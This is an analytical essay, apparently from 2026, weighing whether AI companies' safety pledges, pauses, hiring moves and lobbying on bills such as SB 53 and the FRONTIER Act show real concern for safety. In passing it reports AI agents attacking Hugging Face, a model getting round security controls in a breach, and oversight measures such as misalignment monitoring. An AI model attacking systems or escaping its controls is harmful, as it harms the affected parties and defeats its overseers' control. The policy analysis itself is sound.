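Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic had decided it needed a higher standard than it had yet reached. Anthropic itself decides when it is ready, and *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

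Outsiders cannot easily check whether a company has delayed work it does in private. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its chips to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside would expose such a blatant trick. That seems right about an outright lie, which would also be dangerous for a company that had just sold shares to the public. But insiders seem less likely to object if the company merely described a gap in its schedule in a flattering way. The embedded evaluators could settle the question by checking whether the data, chips and staff were ready in November.

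Investors did not seem to expect the delay to cost them much. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Share prices move for many reasons, and these shares had been listed for only 11 days. But if investors reward companies for announcing caution, even an insincere company has a reason to announce it.

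Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers. This delayed some launches and may be the most direct financial sacrifice of the four, because a finished model earns little until it is released, and customers can see whether it is on sale. The pause costs Anthropic less than it might have because the company had released Claude Fable 5.2 three weeks before the announcement, so it still had a new product to sell. The condition for ending the pause is also flexible unless the company says how much the classifiers must improve.

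Anthropic has a separate measure for recursive self-improvement, which the release pause doesn't address by itself because the company's researchers could still use a model that the public couldn't buy. Whenever Anthropic finishes training a model that goes beyond the current frontier, its researchers will wait 14 days before using it to help make later models more capable. Amodei called the wait an experiment. He wants a law to require 60 to 90 days at first, but has not adopted the longer wait himself.

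As a fourth measure, Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, on top of the dozens it had transferred from its core capability teams in recent months. They came from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and went to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The transfer is large compared with Olson's rough count of 373 safety staff at four companies, and it is strong evidence of changed priorities if it lasts. But Anthropic gives up less by lending out pretraining staff while there is no pretraining to do, so where they work once the next run is under way will be better evidence.

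Anthropic announced all four measures in one essay, along with less costly ones such as fixing more than 18,000 security faults. Amodei presented them as evidence that he believes in the principles he wants Congress to adopt. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, noted that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions were growing. A company lobbying for a law has a reason to show that it can operate under it. Outsiders should therefore not count the measures as four independent signals, even though each has its own cost.

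### Six weeks or three days

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", since American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The next day the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). In the group's model, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate Lifland thought was slightly too low.

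Amodei was talking about when Anthropic's next model will be ready compared with its rivals' models, while Lifland was talking about when dangerous capabilities will arrive. That depends on many other things, including research that Anthropic never stopped. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a footnote in which Amodei says smaller-scale research continues and will make up "some (but far from all) of the delay".

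Some invented numbers show how both claims can be true. Suppose that continuing research makes up 40% of the lost time. The next model is then late by

42 × 0.6 ≈ 25 days.

If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival, it has given up more than a quarter of its lead. Now suppose that only a tenth of the progress towards dangerous capabilities depends on when this particular model is ready, because the rest comes from better algorithms, other models and AI systems that are already doing research. Dangerous capabilities are then late by

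25 × 0.1 = 2.5 days.

So the delay could be expensive for Anthropic without making anyone much safer, because it might postpone dangerous capabilities very little. But it could also help prevent theft. If thieves would have stolen the model's weights in December and can't steal them in February, the six weeks were worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same date.

Lifland thought more of the 14-day wait than of the pretraining delay. He estimated that if Anthropic kept up the wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait is shorter than the pretraining delay but has a larger effect because it applies to every new frontier model and interrupts the loop in which each model helps to build the next, whereas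 the pretraining delay happens once. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these figures are medians of wide ranges.

The mathematician Olle Häggström made a rougher calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposed that six more generations of Claude separate today's models from one that nobody can stop. Six waits of 14 days would then give humanity 84 extra days. Even this is generous, because it assumes that progress stops during each wait, whereas researchers could continue working with the previous model. Häggström had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50, but after reading the new essay he changed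 the 50 to 85.

### Stopping only if others stop

Anthropic took the November steps alone, but the larger slowdown it favours depends on others. In June, Amodei told ABC News that countries and AI laboratories would all have to agree to a pause, according to 6abc's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*. By November he was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. He instead supports slower progress under common rules. Anthropic has said that the industry should adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible.

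OpenAI has written of "pacing capabilities when needed" to keep its safeguards ahead of the risk. That condition does not mention rivals, so OpenAI could in principle slow down alone, but OpenAI decides when the need arises. It also endorsed the July letter on coordinated pacing. Google DeepMind, too, has conditionally supported a pause. But the day before Amodei's second essay, as Constantin noted, it credited Gemini's latest leap to self-improvement, which is what Amodei most wants to limit.

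These positions leave the most important terms open, so a company can support a pause for years without ever having to begin one. "Everyone" might mean the four or five leading American companies, or it might include every Chinese developer with enough chips. A slowdown could cover pretraining, reinforcement learning, internal use or all research into capabilities, and OpenAI's conduct in August shows how much a company can continue while one of these is on hold. The companies also haven't agreed on what would trigger a slowdown, who would verify it or when it would end. Amodei added in November that "if we ever came to believe differently" about whether AI can be built safely, "we would stop", but he named no test result or incident that would change his mind.

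There is still a serious argument for waiting. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, imagined a company that thinks things have about an 80% chance of going well if it stays in the race and 60% if it leaves the race to others. By that company's estimates, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely.

This assumes that stopping would have no effect on the others. Suppose instead that there is a probability q that they would stop too, and that the chance of a good outcome would then be 95%, a figure added here for illustration. Stopping alone is the better choice if

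0.95q + 0.60(1 − q) > 0.80,

which means that q must be above 57%. If the careful company improves the odds only from 60% to 65% by staying, the threshold falls to 14%. The dispute therefore turns on two questions that no outsider can answer with confidence: how much safer the careful company really makes the race, and how far its example would influence the rest.

On the first, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's presence helps as much as Amodei believes. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which rivals copy Anthropic's good practices. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies soon take an interest in it. Mowshowitz likes the idea but replies that Anthropic also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that the safety standard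 at the "top" is still far too low. On the second, Amodei's account slightly weakens his own case, because rivals that copy Anthropic's practices so readily might also copy a longer delay.

Häggström rejects this kind of calculation. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to put it off, whatever others do. Lifland would start with a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He also doubts that a year or two is enough time to learn how to align superintelligence, so he thinks a purely American slowdown would not make the risk very small.

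### The Pentagon contract

Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in February 2026, after refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The administration then designated the company a supply chain risk, which can drive away other government suppliers and so may cost it more than the contract. In an interview on 28 February, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Amodei defended these two "red lines" on grounds of democratic values and human oversight, and argued that Congress should set formal limits.

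This is the easiest sacrifice to verify, because the US government imposed it publicly. Anthropic also faced direct competition, as OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating for work on terms it had refused. The refusal may have partly offset the loss by helping Anthropic recruit, since it attracts people who admire its principles, and many Google and OpenAI employees wanted their own companies to resist the same demands. But Anthropic could hardly have been sure beforehand that these benefits would outweigh the harm from a dispute with the government.

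The refusal is evidence only that Anthropic was careful about how a customer could use its models. In the same month, it gave way on how fast it would build them by removing its promise to pause training, partly because rivals would not do the same. One example of each is limited evidence, but the difference is a reason not to treat the Pentagon dispute as proof of caution in general.

Critics also object to the military work that Anthropic kept, which counted against the company in the AI Safety Index. The company's red lines ruled out only two uses, so it could keep to them and still contribute to serious harm.

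### The five tests applied

The columns in this table follow the five tests for an indicator: what the company gave up, whether outsiders can check it, how it compares with earlier conduct, what else might explain it, and whether it lasts when a rival moves ahead.

| Decision | Given up | Outside check | Earlier conduct | Other motives | Under rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos restriction | About two months of general sales | Good on access, poor on cost | Held back its first chatbot in 2022 | Scarce chips, liability, publicity | Untested, as the model was ahead of trend |
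| OpenAI's summer pause | Two weeks of some training, largest run on hold | Mostly its own account | Resumed tests within two days in early July | Compromised systems, legal risk | Began a larger model on 28 August |
| OpenAI's September pause | Use of its most capable models | Mostly its own account | Much stricter than in July | Intense public scrutiny | Unclear |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Several weeks of some training | Disclosed afterwards | No similar pause known | Incidents, planned share sale | OpenAI had paused too |
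| Pretraining delay | At least six weeks | Staff and embedded evaluators | First without an incident | Lobbying, investors | Test comes in January |
| Release pause | Sales of finished models | Good | Broader than the Mythos restriction | Liability, lobbying | Untested |
| 14-day wait | Two weeks of research use per model | Staff and embedded evaluators | New | Lobbying | Untested |
| Staff transfers | Over 100 capabilities staff | Partial | Follows moves of dozens of capabilities staff and about 150 product engineers | Protecting trade secrets | Depends on whether they stay |
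| Pentagon refusal | A contract and official favour | Very good | Kept existing limits | Recruitment, reputation | Held while rivals negotiated |

A lack of concern is a poor explanation for most of these decisions, especially Anthropic's, because an unconcerned company would have little reason to move its senior capabilities researchers or turn down the Pentagon. Competitive pressure better explains why the decisions didn't go further. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait while asking for a law that would require everyone to wait at least 60, and it delayed one stage of training while letting the research around it continue. But the pressure did not rule out every precaution. Anthropic accepted a six-week delay in November, when by Amodei's own account it was in a close race, which makes it harder to argue that the company could never have accepted such a delay before.

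## What companies ask of lawmakers

A law binds a company even when a rival moves ahead, which is when companies are most likely to break voluntary promises. Supporting a law can therefore be good evidence of a company's priorities. But laws also burden competitors, so a company may support one because it expects the law to burden them more.

### When support for a law is informative

Suppose a rule would cost a company C but gain it G through good publicity and the burden on its rivals. Leaders who care only about profit will support the rule if G > C. Leaders who also value the extra safety at V will support it if G + V > C. So support is evidence of concern about safety only when C is larger than G. Opposition suggests that V is small, either because the leaders don't care much about safety or because they think the rule wouldn't make anyone safer.

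How much a large company gains from an audit requirement depends heavily on who is exempt. A $20 million yearly audit would cost 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 20% for one that takes in $100 million. If the law exempts the smaller company, the larger one still pays $20 million but no longer benefits from the burden on its rival.

A company risks less by supporting a bill that is unlikely to pass. A duty that would cost it $1 billion has an expected cost of only $50 million if the bill has a 5% chance of passing. A company's position on a bill close to a vote is therefore better evidence of how seriously it takes safety than a general call for regulation.

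### Four bills and five companies

| Bill | Central duty | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Safety plan, ability to shut a model down, reasonable care against catastrophe | Opposed | Sought changes, then gave cautious support | Opposed | Opposed | Musk supported it |
| SB 53, California (signed 2025) | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Opposed, then in 2026 asked for a stricter version | Supported | Not known | Lobbied against it | Not known |
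| RAISE Act, New York (signed 2025) | Much the same as SB 53 | Welcomed the signing | Called an early version too broad, welcomed the signing | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| FRONTIER Act, US House (introduced 2026) | Audits, incident reports and, for the largest developers, continuing outside assessment | Supports parts | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |

"Not known" doesn't mean neutral, because companies often lobby through trade associations.

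SB 1047 is a good baseline because it was the first of these bills and the most demanding of the state ones. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier models instead. According to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, the bill's author, Scott Wiener, replied that Congress had not acted and probably would not. He said the bill would only require large developers "to do what they've already committed to doing", which was to test their models for catastrophic risk. The bill also covered any company doing business in California, so it would have applied to OpenAI's main American rivals too. Competitive pressure is therefore a weak explanation for OpenAI's opposition, though a company could sincerely prefer one national law.

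Anthropic first asked legislators to soften SB 1047. After they made some of the changes it wanted, it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk also supported the bill, but his company xAI later had one of the weakest safety records of any frontier developer, so a single endorsement is weak evidence of a developer's commitment to safety. Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought it set strict standards based on a model's size without considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

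SB 53 required less, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that industry lobbying had weakened it further. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) urged California to avoid duplicating other governments' rules. The company noted that it intended to sign the EU Code and had agreed to let a federal agency evaluate its models. If California had accepted those commitments in place of its own rules, SB 53 would have added little to OpenAI's duties.

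A year later, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the same law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The reversal could reflect a real change of mind, since the company had just learned how badly its own controls could fail, or it could be a response to bad publicity shortly before a planned share sale. Fortune (2026) reported an expert's view that OpenAI's motives might be mixed, because tougher rules can also protect a company from competitors.

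OpenAI still wants a single national rulebook, as it did in 2024, but it has changed its tactics towards the states and the amount of regulation it says it would accept in exchange. In a company post, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, describes its current approach as "reverse federalism", in which similar state laws become the basis for a national standard. OpenAI also negotiated over a California chatbot law named after Adam Raine, according to *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026).

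### What OpenAI and Amodei want from Congress

On 9 September 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national rules. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI's proposed rules included independent assessment, monitoring for misalignment, prompt written notice when a model gets round security controls, and alignment tests that a model must pass before deployment. Stanciuc warned that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind of regulation.

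OpenAI also backed four California bills, and Newsom signed two of them that week. One sets criteria for recognising organisations that verify AI systems. The other creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from auditing compliance with state law. A software trade association opposed both because they would add to a patchwork of rules. The two laws may prove useful, but they mainly regulate auditors, so OpenAI gave up very little by supporting them.

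Anthropic had already gone further. In Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, it asked for government power to block dangerous deployments and for fines that rise with a company's global revenue. In his November essay, Amodei set out five principles for a law:

- Developers would assess the risks of every frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, not just before release.
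- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and the government could block a training run as well as a release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the access of an employee.
- A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.
- An agency would hold back models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

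Parekh notes that the power to block training, combined with the capability thresholds, would be close to a licence to train. He adds that Amodei had considered limiting the computing power used for capabilities research but now prefers thresholds, because they reward a company for making its models safer.

In an essay of their own published the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which developers would raise only as safeguards proved effective. But, as Parekh points out, they named no waiting period and no one to enforce the limits.

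Some of these proposals would require much more of the companies than they do now, while others would mostly turn existing practice into law.

| Duty | Proposed by | What it would add for the proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent assessment | OpenAI | A good deal, since outsiders now examine its models by invitation |
| Alignment tests before deployment | OpenAI | Potentially a lot, since a failure could stop a launch |
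| Monitoring for misalignment | OpenAI | Little, since it has required this for its most capable models since August |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Little at first, but it could no longer send them away |
| Risk assessment of internal models | Anthropic | Little, since its risk reports already cover unreleased models |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Anthropic | At least 46 days for each new frontier model |
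| Power to block training | Anthropic | A great deal |

The most informative items are those that would let someone else stop the company. The waiting period is also hard to explain as self-interest. If it covered only models that go beyond the current frontier, as Anthropic's own 14-day wait does, it would slow the leader and let rivals catch up. In September, Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was proposing to set the pace of a race his own company was winning. That is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but a company that wanted only to protect its lead would be unlikely to choose this one.

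Amodei and OpenAI also differ on liability. Amodei wrote, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits when it fails to take reasonable care. In April 2026 OpenAI testified for an Illinois bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. Its witness warned of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". That may be a real problem, and a national standard could solve it without limiting liability.

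### Who pays, who is exempt and who enforces

The FRONTIER Act is the best test of David Sacks' charge of regulatory capture, because OpenAI supports parts of it and its text is detailed enough to show whether it would shut out smaller competitors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the bill grew out of a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years and that one safety group thought did too little about advanced AI. OpenAI had never before backed a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

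The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover only developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, which leaves out almost all start-ups and universities. Those it covers would publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the government about serious incidents. The heavier duties depend on a developer's size over the previous three years:

- With revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on developing AI, a developer must publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and pay a registration fee.
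- With revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent, it must also hire a licensed organisation to assess its precautions continually and report at least every six months.

Sacks' charge doesn't fit these tiers well. A company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford an auditor, and one that has spent $5 billion would still be exempt from the most expensive duty. That duty would apply to OpenAI, which spends far more.

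The threshold for computing power has a different weakness, which is that officials could raise it but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models could fall below it, including new ones from the largest companies. Anthropic proposed a threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations.

Developers would choose and pay their own auditors. The bill bars them from tying payment to the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The organisations that assess the largest developers would have a stronger reason to be strict, because they could lose their licence if a model they had verified proved inadequately protected. But the standard they would apply is weak, because it requires only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An optimist about AI could accept a very high risk under that standard.

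A new official in the Commerce Department would write the rules, and the US Attorney General and participating states could sue. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation, so a year-long violation would cost up to $365 million, less than 0.3% of the $131 billion Anthropic had on hand when it filed to sell shares. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could also suspend its development, release or internal use. Disobeying that order could bring fines of up to $10 million a day.

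The bill would require developers to report a loss of control over a model within 72 hours, so OpenAI would probably have had to tell the US government about this year's Medicare breach within three days of finding it. But the bill's reporting rules would not require developers to tell the victim, so Australia might have waited just as long to find out as it did. If a developer redacted a report required by the bill, it would have to give officials the full version, so they could judge whether the redactions were justified.

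In return, developers would get relief from state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law as targets of a clause that would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. The clause would leave laws protecting children in place. It is probably the bill's greatest attraction for a company that has wanted one set of rules since 2024. Anthropic says it would accept such a clause only in a federal law at least as strong as its own proposal, and the FRONTIER Act falls short of that proposal on fines and on the threshold. Amodei wants any federal law to be "primarily" a floor that states can exceed.

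So the text better supports the charge that large companies prefer one federal regulator, which may move slowly, to several state legislatures, which can keep tightening their rules. It gives little support to the harsher claim that they want to crush small companies. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and officials took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules, the largest developers might not have to hire an assessor until the middle of 2028. In September, Amodei warned of a far more damaging attack by AI agents within just six to twelve months.

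No AI bill had reached the House floor by 17 September, although eleven had cleared committee (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats will control both chambers from January, but a bill also needs President Trump's signature, and he has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX" (ABC News). The companies therefore risk less than it seems when they ask Congress for rules, because they may never have to comply with them.

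### Money in the 2026 elections

Super PACs funded largely by people in the AI industry spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races in 2026, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The AI money came through two opposing networks. The cryptocurrency industry's groups spent about $170 million, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

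| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light rules and a national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main backers named | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg Brockman and his wife | Anthropic, Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Spent on Alex Bores' primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress and lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. About two-fifths of the $50.7 million that the networks spent on primaries went to this race, based on figures in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Both networks then became much more cautious, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

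The attack on Bores is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public position. The company welcomed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Six months later, a network that Brockman, its president, helps to fund had spent millions to keep Bores, who co-wrote the law, out of Congress. The money was Brockman's, not OpenAI's, and he may disagree with colleagues. But he also co-signed the November essay calling for shared limits on AI, and his political spending is better evidence than that essay of which laws he wants.

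Anthropic's spending matches its statements more closely. It gave millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that none of it went to elections. The condition is weaker than it seems, because money for other work can free up the group's other funds for campaigning. Amodei's $1 million donation was not much of a sacrifice for the head of a company about to go public at a valuation above $1 trillion. His time and reputation are probably worth more to the cause than the money.

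Meta created its own political groups in 2025 to influence state elections, and a count of congressional races does not include those elections. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but his comment did not address whether the spending was right.

### A standards body for testing

Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in September, in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had discussed setting up an industry body to test advanced models before release. The talks began before that month's resignations and warnings, so they were not simply a response to bad publicity. They followed a July essay in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Musk suggested instead that American and Chinese developers test one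 another's models.

FINRA is a private organisation funded by the firms it regulates, but American law requires most brokers to join, and FINRA can fine them or expel them from the business. An AI body without such powers would have to rely on its members' goodwill. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour unless someone can make the companies fix what the testers find. Musk's plan also lacks a way to make companies fix faults. Rivals would have a strong motive to find faults but also to exaggerate them, and few companies would want to show an unreleased model to a competitor.

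A testing body would be weak evidence that AI companies had changed their priorities unless its members gave it power over their launches. They could bind themselves without waiting for Congress by signing a contract under which a failed test delays a release and any company that ignores the result pays a large penalty.

### Why companies say they need a law

The best defence of the companies' lobbying is that a company falls behind if it slows down alone, whereas a law delays everyone it covers. For the same reason, an employer can sincerely favour a higher minimum wage even if raising pay before its competitors did would bankrupt it. On this view, it is consistent for Anthropic to wait 14 days while asking for a law that requires at least 60.

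The companies could agree among themselves, as the New York legislators urged in September, but American antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by rivals to delay better products looks much like a cartel's promise to limit supply. Acting for the sake of safety may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, cheap engineering could be dangerous. The Court held that such a group could not defend itself by arguing that competition was bad for public safety.

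Companies can usually share methods for finding dangerous behaviour or adopt a common test without much legal risk, provided each stays free to decide what to build and when to sell it. An agreement to cap the speed of research or delay the next generation of models would be much riskier. For this reason, Amodei wanted governments to help companies reach the agreements in his September plan.

Antitrust law is also a convenient excuse. It restricts agreements with rivals, but a company may still delay its own model, give evaluators access or say publicly what test result would make it stop. Competitors may also lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt other businesses, as the Supreme Court held in 1961. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could therefore draft a single pacing bill and present it to Congress with little legal risk. So far they have made separate proposals, which differ most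 on who could order a company to stop.
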